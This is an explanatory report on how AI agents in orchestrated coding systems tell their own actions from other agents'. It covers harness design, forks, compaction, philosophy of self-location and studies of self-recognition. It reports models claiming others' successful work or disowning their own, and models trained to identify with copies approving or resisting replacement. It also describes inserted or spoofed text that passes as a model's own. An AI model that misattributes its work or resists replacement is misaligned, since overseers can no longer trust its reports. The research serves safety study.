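# How AI agents in orchestrated systems keep track of which actions are their own

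## Orchestrators, subagents and what each of them can see

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, generates a request for an action such as running a command, reads the result, and continues until it has finished its task. In an orchestrated system, several agents share one task. An orchestrator divides the task, starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it, and combines their reports. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and change software at a user's request, both offer subagents.

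Each agent in such a system has to identify which messages it wrote, which changes it made and what its job is. A human worker remembers most of this, but a model has to infer it from the text it can read at that moment, which ordinary software assembles.

Developers split work this way for speed, since independent parts can run at the same time, and to keep clutter out of the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to Codex, warns that a conversation full of test logs and exploration notes can become less reliable over time. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, note that a user of Codex or Claude Code can enable delegation with one sentence. But when they drew tasks at random, each to build a whole program or library, delegating cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent, and the resulting code passed only slightly more of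 the hidden tests, a gain of roughly 1 to 5 percentage points.

Most coding products can run several agents, but actual use varies. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine support work by several agents. Of the 7,244 production sessions in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), 563 (7.8%) ever started a subagent, usually just one at a time. How often agents delegate also depends heavily on the model. On questions about large codebases in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 delegated in 96% and 99% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had an equivalent tool and used it in about 1%.

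### The loop and the harness

Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the text the model reads, runs the commands the model outputs and starts other agents.

In each pass of the loop, the harness sends a text to the model, which returns a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the tests". The harness runs the call, appends the call and its result to the text, and sends everything again. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. In the first pass, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second it reads the two relevant files, in the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and in the fourth it reports to the user that all three now pass.

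A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces an output, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that each request from Codex carries the whole conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. OpenAI deliberately keeps these requests stateless so that its servers don't have to store the conversation between requests. When the model writes in the fourth pass that it has fixed the bug, its evidence that it did so is the edit a few lines earlier in its context.

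### Role tags

The harness gives the model its input as separate items, each with a role tag that shows what kind of source the item came from. Bolin lists four tags for Codex, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The model's own messages carry the assistant tag.

Text tagged "user" doesn't always come from the human. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a user-tagged item that gives the working directory and the type of command shell, and it can insert another that gathers standing instructions from several sources. If the working directory changes later, Codex adds a further user-tagged note. Anthropic's kit for building agents also returns tool output to the model in user messages, as a distinct type of content. Role tags mainly indicate how much weight a model should give a piece of text, and they are only a rough guide to who wrote it.

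### One delegation, step by step

In an invented example, a user asks an orchestrator to speed up a web service and get its tests passing. The orchestrator opens the configuration file `settings.yaml` and raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, but does not commit the edit to the project's version history. It then assigns subagent A to add a cache and subagent B to fix the failing tests. All three agents are copies of one model and work on the same files, which the user also has open in an editor.

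The orchestrator starts B by making a tool call, as it would to run a command. In Claude Code, the tool is named Agent, and the call contains a prompt that the orchestrator has written. According to Anthropic, the orchestrator can pass information to a subagent that starts fresh only through this prompt, so the prompt has to include any file path, error message or decision the subagent will need. If the orchestrator leaves out the timeout, B can't learn from its prompt that anyone changed it.

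The harness then opens a second context, puts the prompt in it and starts a second loop. By default, Anthropic's harness runs B on the same model and in the same working directory as the orchestrator. The orchestrator's user can instead ask for a worktree, a separate copy of the repository for B alone. OpenAI's service for hosted agents similarly gives the coordinator and its subagents one shared filesystem, and OpenAI tells developers that agents editing the same files must coordinate.

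B now runs its own loop. It may read thirty files and run the tests a dozen times, but none of this enters the orchestrator's context. When B produces an answer without a tool call, the harness delivers that final message to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator learns what B did from a report that B writes, perhaps a paragraph long. But B's side effects, meaning the changes it makes outside its own context, appear in the repository at once, whether or not B mentions them in the report.

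In Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The orchestrator can also send a finished subagent more work, and the subagent resumes with its full history, including its earlier tool calls.

### What a subagent inherits

A fresh subagent in Claude Code sees nothing of the conversation between the orchestrator and the user, and none of the files that the orchestrator has read. Anthropic lists what its context does hold at the start:

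- a system prompt of its own, with a few details about its environment
- the prompt that the orchestrator wrote
- the project's standing instruction files
- a snapshot of the repository's status in git, the version-control program
- any skills (reusable packets of instructions) that its definition names
- in some set-ups, a list of the other named agents in the session

The built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning start without the instruction files and git snapshot that other subagents receive. Starting a subagent without the parent's history is also the usual design elsewhere. OpenHands, Hermes, Pi and OpenClaw all do this in the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues.

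The alternative is a fork, a new agent that starts with a copy of its parent's context. Forks suit tasks that would need too much explaining. In Claude Code, a fork has the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. It also costs less than a fresh subagent that needs the same background, because its first request can reuse computation from the parent's.

When Codex forks an agent, a parameter sets how many turns of the parent's history the new agent receives, up to all of them. But in the July 2026 version that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the harness copies only the system, developer and user messages and the parent's final answers from those turns. It drops the intermediate tool calls and the reasoning.

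| What the new agent can read | Fresh subagent, Claude Code | Fork, Claude Code | Fork, Codex (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages | No | Yes | Yes, for the turns it inherits |
| The parent's final answers | No | Yes | Yes, for the turns it inherits |
| The parent's tool calls | No | Yes | No |

Suppose subagent A is a fork, created after the orchestrator told the user in a final answer that the timeout was now 60 seconds. In Claude Code, A's context would contain both that statement and the edit it refers to, while in Codex it would contain only the statement. In both products, the copied statement is on the orchestrator's side of the conversation, where A will also write. Whether the orchestrator's earlier actions count as A's own is partly a matter of definition.

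Each agent therefore has to be told which one it is. When a developer turns on multi-agent work in OpenAI's API, OpenAI adds instructions that the developer cannot remove. The orchestrator's version begins by identifying it as `/root`, the primary agent of a team. The subagents' version contains no name, so a subagent learns its name from the address on the messages it receives. Its instructions explain that it is an agent in a team and that it may see messages addressed to a path beginning with `/root/`, which indicates its identity.

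Little else separates the agents. The same instructions describe them all as equally capable and equipped with the same tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that only context, scaffolding (here, the harness) and the underlying model differentiate one agent from another. It also reports that when 30 agents on the same model were started at the same moment to build a game, 18 chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. The orchestrator in the invented repository therefore could not recognise its own work by its style, because A or B could have written any edit that looks like its own.

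### Reports that arrive in the middle of another conversation

In the simplest form of delegation, the orchestrator waits for the subagent to finish, but current products mostly let the orchestrator continue while the subagent runs. Codex starts a subagent and immediately returns control to the main agent, according to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), so the subagent can be working before the main agent has planned the rest of the task. Claude Code also runs subagents in the background by default. The orchestrator's tool call immediately returns a note that the subagent has started, and the subagent's report arrives in a later turn.

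By then the user may have asked about something else, and another subagent may have reported. B's message arrives among these, written in the first person by a copy of the same model, and the orchestrator needs a label to tell it apart from the user's words and its own.

Harnesses label a subagent's report in different ways. Barbaste and colleagues found in the code of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that it inserts background results as synthetic user messages. OpenAI puts a header on each message between agents that gives its type, sender and recipient. Anthropic delivers a background report inside a notification marked as an automated event, with a header that identifies the text as a subagent's and states that any instruction or claim of approval in it carries no authority from the user. Claude Code first scans the report for lines that imitate the start of a human's or the model's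 turn, and inserts a backslash so that they read as ordinary text. This is useful because the subagent may have copied such lines from a file or web page without anyone reviewing them.

### Compaction

When a long task overflows the context window, the harness performs compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Anthropic's version keeps the most recent exchanges and tries to keep key decisions, but the company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It advises users to put lasting rules in the project's instruction file, which the harness includes in every request. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary on request and the harness used it as the new starting text. Now OpenAI's servers send Codex a shorter list of items, one of which holds an encrypted representation of the earlier conversation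 that people cannot read.

Compaction can remove an agent's direct evidence of what it did. Before compaction, the orchestrator's context contains the tool call that raised the timeout. Afterwards, it may contain only a line such as "timeout raised to 60 seconds", which is true but omits who raised it.

Each agent also compacts its context on its own schedule. OpenAI compacts the root agent's context and each subagent's separately, and in Claude Code, compacting the main conversation doesn't change the subagents' transcripts. After a few hours, the orchestrator, A and B can hold three different records of the same work, each most detailed about that agent's own recent steps.

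### The reverted file

An hour into the invented task, the orchestrator opens `settings.yaml` again and finds the timeout back at 30 seconds. B may have found a test that expects 30 and restored the old value. A may have abandoned a failed experiment with a git command that returns every file to its last committed state, erasing the orchestrator's edit along with its own. The user may have undone the change in the editor. Or the orchestrator may have put the value back itself, before a compaction removed the record. The orchestrator can't use git to find out, because it never committed its edit, so the restored file matches the last commit and git shows no change.

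The situation raises three questions, and an agent can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

The orchestrator's context contains the sentence "I put the settings file back the way it was." B wrote this in its report, but the sentence is in the first person and some harnesses put it under the user tag, so the orchestrator could mistake it for the user's decision and leave the file alone. It could also mistake the sentence for its own and tell the user that it reverted the file.

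A correctly labelled message establishes only what its sender claims to have done. Agent B may have restored the file without mentioning it, or may report a change as its own when agent A had already made it. The harness can tell the agents apart because it gives each one an identifier and runs all their commands, but that information reaches the models only if the harness puts it in their contexts.

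**What is my job here?** Suppose A notices the old timeout value, 30, while still working on the cache. If A started fresh, it has an assignment about a cache and no reason to think 30 is wrong. If A is a fork, its context begins with the user's request for the whole job, continues with the orchestrator's plan for dividing it, and ends with the narrow instruction to add a cache. Restoring the timeout is the orchestrator's job, but A could mistake it for its own because the orchestrator's messages appear in A's context where A's own would be.

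## What makes an action an agent's own

Suppose that, according to the harness's records, B put the timeout back to 30 seconds because a failing test expected that value, and the orchestrator tells the user, "I reverted the file." Whether this is true depends on what "I" refers to. The orchestrator runs on the same model as B, started B, and gave B the job that led to the edit, so the revert was its own action in three senses. But B made the edit in a different run and under a different name, so in those two senses the action was not the orchestrator's.

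### Five tests

Each of these senses gives a test of ownership. Take an agent X and an action, which may be a message, a tool call or a change that follows from one. The action is X's own by each test if the following holds:

- Same weights: the model that produced the action has exactly the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) that X runs on.
- Same run: the request for the action appeared in the model's output during X's run. A run starts when the harness starts the agent, so it does not include history copied from another agent.
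- Same name or role: the agent that produced the action held the name or role that X holds now, such as `/root/b` or "tester".
- Same causal origin: the chain of events that led to the action includes an output of X's.
- Same delegated authority: the action fell within a task or permission that X now holds, whoever carried it out.

The causal test is very broad. The orchestrator started A and B with tool calls, so every edit they make counts as the orchestrator's own. If A's cache breaks a test and B rewrites the test in response, the rewrite counts as A's own as well. The authority test can be too strict, because it allows an agent to truthfully disown everything it did without permission. If B had no permission to touch the settings file, the revert does not count as B's own, even though B issued the command.

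The table applies the tests to some hard cases, mostly from the invented repository.

| Action, and the agent whose own it may be | Weights | Run | Name | Cause | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's timeout edit: is it A's, if A is a fork made afterwards? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The same edit: is it the orchestrator's, after compaction? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
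| The same edit: is it the orchestrator's, after the user switches it to another model? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's repair of a test: is it the orchestrator's? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same repair: does it belong to a new agent that takes over B's name and job? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The orchestrator forwards B's words to the user: is that message B's? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
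| A script that A started deletes a file after A has finished: is the deletion A's? | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

In the fork case, the edit counts as A's own only under the weights test. But A has good reason to think it made the edit, because in Claude Code the copied tool call appears in its context just as its own calls do.

After compaction, by contrast, all five tests agree that the edit is still the orchestrator's own, but the orchestrator may no longer have the tool call that would show it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives exact definitions of several possible selves so that models can be trained on them. Under the narrowest definition, the model is one running process and its live context. Adding text in the ordinary course of an exchange leaves that self intact, but replacing the content of the context, as compaction does, would end one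 agent and start another. The user could then no longer ask the agent that made the morning's edits about them. It seems more useful to treat compaction as an event within a run, since the loop, the agent's identifier and its task all continue.

When an orchestrator forwards agent B's message "I fixed the failing tests", the forwarding is the orchestrator's action and the fixing is B's. The usual rule in philosophy is that "I" refers to whoever produces it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives a counterexample. If someone leaves a note reading "I am not here now" on the door of a colleague who is off sick, the "I" plausibly refers to the colleague. Similarly, the "I" in the forwarded message refers to B, and a reader who applies the usual rule will credit the orchestrator with B's fix.

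The script shows why it helps to separate an action from its effects. A issued the command that started the script, so starting it was A's own action by the run test. The deletion an hour later, which no model requested, was an effect of that action. Whether the deletion was authorised depends on whether A's permission lasted after its task ended.

### Weights, conversation or character

Philosophers disagree about what counts as the mind of a language model, if it has one. They are mostly asking who has beliefs and desires, not who edited a file, but their answers support different tests of whether an action is an agent's own.

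*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers to the simplest view, that the agent is the model itself. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single character fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres, and one processor may serve many conversations at once.

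Chalmers's answer is close to the run test. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads. A thread can continue even if the service switches models during the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. Of the candidates Chalmers discusses, they prefer the virtual instance, which is one model taking part in one conversation.

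The argument rests on how a model uses earlier text. As it processes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores internal results that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to results stored at earlier positions. Some of what these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the next line. A different model that took over partway through the line could not use the stored results. It would have to process the transcript afresh and might end the line with "habit" instead.

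Others doubt that there is any lasting mind in the conversation. Jonathan Birch, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin discuss, calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because he thinks the transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next too weakly. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the mind is instead in the character that the user and the model sustain between them, so it can persist even if several models take turns producing it. They defend this as plausible, assuming that a thing has mental states if attributing them is the efficient way to predict what it will do. Their account is about conversations with a human user, whereas a subagent's only conversation partner may be another copy of the same model.

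Beckmann and Butlin also consider views that tie a mind to a persona, a stable set of values and traits that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On what they call the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the machinery in a model that produces that persona, wherever it appears. The orchestrator, A and B would normally all have the assistant persona, so on the model-persona view they would be one mind. That might be the right account of minds, but it doesn't help identify which agent reverted the file.

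Forks also pose a problem for the virtual instance view. A fork in Claude Code can reuse its parent's stored computation. If a mind is connected to its past through those stored results, the fork is as closely connected to the timeout edit as its parent is, so one edit belongs to two agents.

Asking the models does not answer the question, because training can change what they say. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues for each kind of self. The answers stated what "I" refers to and when that self ends, but contained no preferences or goals. Hao and Ho then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same self. The figures below are averages over the five models.

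| What the training identified "I" with | Responses that called the identical copy "me" |
|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% |
| The weights | 70% |
| The model family | 39% |
| The goal | 80% |
| The preferences | 83% |
| The running process | 0% |

The training also affected choices that were not mentioned in it. Models trained to identify with their weights approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical copy in 74% of responses, but by an unrelated system in only 18%. Models trained to identify with their running process approved of these replacements in 11% and 5% of responses, respectively. The models were choosing between options in hypothetical scenarios, and each model had only one training run per self-concept. Hao and Ho did not ask the models who had performed a past action. But the results show that training on 1,200 short dialogues can lead a model to state "that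 copy is me", so such a statement is weak evidence about which actions are the model's own.

### Knowing which agent one is

Even with an agreed definition, an agent can apply it to itself only if it knows which of the agents described in a record it is. Philosophers studied this problem, known as self-location, long before language-model agents existed.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

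Perry asks what he came to believe when he stopped and looked in his own cart. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Any other description of him has the same problem, because he would look in his own cart only if he believed that he was the person described. Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs". For example, two lost campers who trust the same guidebook can agree with every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

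David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) gives a purer case. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argues that each god could know all this and still not know which of the two he is.

Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. To believe a proposition is to place oneself in one of those worlds. The two gods already know which world they are in, so they have no more propositions to learn. A property, by contrast, is a set of possible individuals. "Lives on the tallest mountain" is true of one god and false of the other, although they share a world, so no set of worlds corresponds to it. Neither god knows whether he himself has that property. Lewis calls the knowledge they lack *de se*,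 "of oneself".

A complete trace puts agents in a similar position. Suppose it records that `/root` raised the timeout, `/root/b` restored it, and `/root/a` added the cache. All three agents can read this and believe every line. To conclude "I restored it", B also needs to know that it is `/root/b`. Adding the line "`/root/b` is `/root/b`" to the trace would not help, and the line "you are `/root/b`" would be false for two of the three readers.

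A model's output depends on its weights and its context, plus some randomness in the choice of words. If three copies of a model had only this trace in their contexts, they would assign the same probabilities to every possible answer to "which one are you?", so they could not all answer reliably. For them to do so, something outside the shared trace has to differ between them, such as a system prompt or the address on a message.

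Lewis describes how someone can use such a difference. In a case he takes from Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself, along with a detailed account of the library. He can't work out who he is from reading alone, but he can if he learns that exactly one person is in surroundings like those he now sees, and that this person is Lingens. An agent could likewise compare its own context with the trace. If its context contains the instruction "fix the failing tests", and the trace shows that only `/root/b` received that instruction, the agent can conclude that it is `/root/b`. The method fails if two agents have matching contexts, as a parent and its fork may until their instructions diverge.

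According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that "I" is special here, arguing that Perry's case shows only something general about explaining actions. Someone waiting for Jones at an airport will signal to a man only if they believe he is Jones, yet nobody concludes that "Jones" is an essential word. Cappelen and Dever may be right about the philosophy, but an agent would still need the identifying belief, as the person at the airport does, and a log that doesn't identify the agent's own actions would still be insufficient.

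### Names on a shared message board

In a case from July 2026, agents used names to solve part of this problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a message board that many OpenAI agents shared. One agent had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task arrived and chose a pseudonym that also began with PHASEONE but had a different ending, which the published version redacts. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it did this to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841.

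These two agents had the same task, so the chosen name could distinguish them where a role could not. The agent that chose the name also had a record of the choice in its own reasoning, which linked the name to itself. Other readers lacked that link, and METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a large project before learning that it was an agent's name, usually the second agent's.

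The assistant tag on a model's own messages is a much weaker kind of name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a thought experiment by Elizabeth Anscombe in which everyone has a different letter on their chest but the same letter, "A", on the inside of their wrist. Each person uses "A" to report their own actions. Anscombe argues that they could all do this correctly without thinking of those actions as things they themselves are doing. "A" at least always refers to the person using it, but in a fork's context, the assistant tag marks the parent's earlier messages as well as the fork's own.

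### Can an agent be wrong about who acted?

People rarely need to consult a record to know whether they are the one in pain. Sydney Shoemaker, developing an idea of Wittgenstein's, argued that some first-person judgements cannot be mistaken about whom they concern. In a tangle of bodies, I might see a broken arm and wrongly think it is mine. But if I feel a pain in the ordinary way, it makes no sense for me to wonder whether it is somebody else's.

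By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, I make an error through misidentification if I know that some person *a* is F, and judge that I am F because I wrongly believe that I am *a*. A judgement is immune to this error if its grounds rule it out, so immunity depends on the grounds as well as the content. "I am jealous" may be immune when I know it by introspection, but not when I overhear my analyst say "Smith is jealous" and wrongly assume that I am the Smith in question.

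Shoemaker (1970) extended the claim to the past, arguing that the immunity is preserved in memory. If I could not have been mistaken about who was in pain at the time, I cannot accurately remember the pain and be mistaken about whose it was.

An agent's judgement about its past edits seems to lack this immunity. Suppose again that A is a fork. It reads the tool call that raised the timeout and learns that some agent made the edit. It then assumes that it is that agent and concludes "I raised the timeout", which is the error in the definition. The reverted file allows a related mistake. The orchestrator may discover that it never touched the file a second time and so lose its evidence for "I did it", but the value is still 30, which is evidence that somebody or something changed it.

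Philosophers call the kind of memory that A has quasi-memory. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, explains that from a quasi-memory of doing something I can infer only that somebody did it, not that it was me. Philosophers dispute whether human memory is like this. *Memory without identity* argues that memories of past episodes do not depend on identifying oneself as the person whose past it was, so their immunity to error through misidentification is a matter of logic. Salje (2024), in *Remember Me?*, agrees with Gareth Evans that quasi-memory fails to undermine the immunity of memory judgements, but rejects his explanation of why. Quasi-memory is a thought experiment for people, but a fork in Claude Code gets something very like it as soon as it starts.

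One could object that an agent does more than read its past. The stored results that Beckmann and Butlin describe also connect it internally to its earlier steps, perhaps in a way comparable to memory. The researchers tested this connection in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. Asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. When the researchers altered the stored results for the assistant's earlier turns but left the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. So the model was drawing on internal traces of those turns when it described itself.

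But those traces do not show who wrote the turns. In this experiment, the researchers gave the model the conversation as ready-made text. Beckmann and Butlin note that a model processing an existing transcript produces essentially the same internal states as when it generated that transcript. If a harness put another copy's message under the assistant tag, the model would form nearly the same states as if it had written the message itself. It may sometimes detect that inserted text is unlike its own writing, but this is an inference about authorship and can be mistaken.

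An agent's judgement about what it is doing now is the best candidate for immunity to misidentification. If an agent writes "I am running the tests" in the same output as the request to run them, it's hard to see how it could have the wrong agent in mind. It could still be wrong about whether the tests are running, since the harness might block the command. It is an open question whether a language model has anything like the introspective grounds Shoemaker had in mind. Even if it does, the immunity does not seem to last, because on the next pass of the loop the request is another item in the context, under a tag that can also mark someone else's words.

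After compaction, even that item may be gone. Perry's *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) retells a story by Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle, then loses his memory through an injury. If the soldier later read an accurate account of the battle, he could admire the hero without knowing that he himself was the hero. Similarly, an orchestrator that finds "timeout raised to 60 seconds" in its summary may not know whether it made the change, and it has less detail to go on than the soldier.

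### The working definition

From here on, an action is an agent's own if the agent's run issued it. The run includes everything the agent has output since the harness started it, before and after any compaction or change of model. It excludes whatever a parent did before a fork. If an agent forwards a message, forwarding it is the agent's own action, but the actions described in the message are not. If an agent starts a script, starting it is the agent's own action, and what the script does later is an effect of that action.

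An observer can check whether an action meets this definition, because the harness can record which run issued each tool call, whatever the agents believe. The definition doesn't settle what a language model's self is or who should answer for any damage. An agent over-claims when it mistakes another run's message or action for its own, and disowns when it mistakes its own for another run's. This report uses separate terms for the other senses of ownership. An orchestrator may have caused or authorised B's edit, or may share weights or a role with B, but the edit is B's own.

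## How a model tells its own words from other people's

Unless the harness identifies who wrote a message, an agent can judge whether the message is its own only from the text in its context and from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes that text.

An agent has to infer who wrote a message, and it can be wrong, because neither the assistant tag nor the model's activations are a protected record of who wrote what. The harness can place any text under the assistant tag, and developers sometimes do this on purpose, which they call prefilling. The activations depend only on the weights and the text, so they can't contain anything about the author that the text doesn't imply.

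### Why writing leaves no special trace

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model processes like any other text. This is why, as Beckmann and Butlin noted, a model's internal states are essentially the same whether it generated a passage or is reading an existing one.

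A model can compute how well a token fits its predictions. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as the token gets less likely. If the software draws tokens from the model's own probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy of the predictions, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how widely the probability is spread across possible tokens. Another writer's text will usually have a different average surprise. But a good fit is only evidence of authorship, not proof, because anyone who writes what the model would have written produces the same fit.

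G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. They had five openly available models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 prompts, and then had each model read all five models' answers under the assistant tag. Every model made more confident (lower-entropy) predictions when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training showed no such difference. The effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

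Part of the mechanism is a pattern in the activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When the researchers pushed the activations towards high surprise, the model's next predictions became less confident. Llama's predictions were also more confident when its own text appeared under the assistant tag than under the user tag. So a model processes familiar and unfamiliar text differently, but whether it can report the difference when asked depends on other mechanisms.

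### What the model was about to say

People often know that they said something because they remember intending to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models have anything comparable. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

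Lindsey then added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence it had read before answering. The model now tended to say it had meant the word, and made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching word's pattern reduced such denials more than adding a random word's pattern did. Adding the pattern after the forced answer, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect.

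The model's answer therefore depended on its state before the word appeared. Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model at least partly uses an earlier representation of what it was going to say, rather than only working out afterward what it would have said.

G. and Lindsey got a related result by a different method. If a user asks Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, the model has usually chosen one before it produces its first token. When the researchers began the answer for it with "Haggis is", the model correctly reported the prefill. They then replaced the stored results for the user's question with those from a question that asked about haggis directly, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. The swap lowered it to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other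 four. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. A swap in the other direction made the model report that answers it had written freely were prefilled.

These reports did not depend on the surprise pattern. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap along the patterns for surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, but applying the rest of the swap changed it completely.

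Stored intentions are a better cue to authorship than style because they are specific to the occasion, but they are not a record of who wrote the text. The model computes them from the same text, and they are there whether the model or the harness supplies the next word. If the harness had happened to insert the food that Llama had already settled on, the intention would have matched the answer, and the model would have had no grounds for disowning it. Stored intentions are also unprotected, since in both experiments the researchers rewrote them and the model's account of its own authorship changed to match.

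Lindsey calls the introspective abilities in the study "highly unreliable". The effect was strongest in the two most capable models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1. Both experiments used short exchanges. G. and Lindsey point out that they did not test agents, whose own text alternates with large amounts of tool output and file contents.

### What compaction removes

Neither experiment involved compaction, but the results suggest that it would remove the evidence that a model had intended to say something. That evidence is in the activations for the text that came before. When a harness replaces that text with a summary, the model computes new activations from the summary. An orchestrator that raised the timeout can then no longer compare the edit with its plan at the time.

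Fit also depends on the original context. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then tried to separate these summaries from human ones by how well each fitted the model's predictions. When Llama 3.1 8B could read the article first, the model's summary ranked above a human one about 99% of the time. Without the article, this fell to 48% for the same summaries, which is no better than chance. Compaction also deletes the text that a model was responding to.

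The new summary can also mislead the orchestrator about who made an edit. In the early version of Codex that Bolin describes, the model wrote its own summary, so a line such as "timeout raised to 60 seconds" would fit the model's predictions well whoever had raised the timeout. That fit is evidence about who wrote the line, but the orchestrator can't use it to identify who made the edit.

### How often models notice inserted text

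Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how well models detect text that someone else has inserted into their output. They used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as the start of the model's reasoning, as the opening words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all its earlier text, and required an immediate "me" or "not me".

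Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted turns. It never disowned its own text in the control trials. Four of the eight models in this test detected almost nothing. These figures underestimate what the models can do, because Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of inserted reasoning with the most helpful prompt the researchers tried. In an orchestrated system, though, nobody normally asks a model whether it wrote the text attributed to it. When the researchers gave 14 models existing conversations, most with one assistant turn replaced, and asked only for more help, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

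Opus 4.5 cited different cues for different types of insertion. In 97% of its explanations for inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, usually a visible reasoning tag that it rarely produces for casual questions. In most of its explanations for inserted openings and earlier turns, it cited a voice unlike its own. Some models that seemed unable to detect insertions needed a bigger difference in style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions that the researchers had rewritten in capital letters, but 96% of those rewritten in the baby talk of internet forums ("h-hewwo").

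In longer coding tasks, the models also used cues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim work if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as a sign of text it hadn't written, but the testing software had accidentally added those tags to GPT-5.2's messages. An orchestrator that used success as a cue would tend to claim B's working repair and disown its own failed one.

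A model can also disagree with inserted text while still treating it as its own. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with moral questions and statements about seeking power. Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position far more often than it had on trivial questions, but almost never said that someone else had written it. In one case the inserted turn condemned waking a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict but treated the inserted turn as its own first response, which it said had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

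### Role probes

If models infer authorship partly from style, style should be able to override a role tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using role probes, which are classifiers that estimate from a model's activations which role the model assigns to a token.

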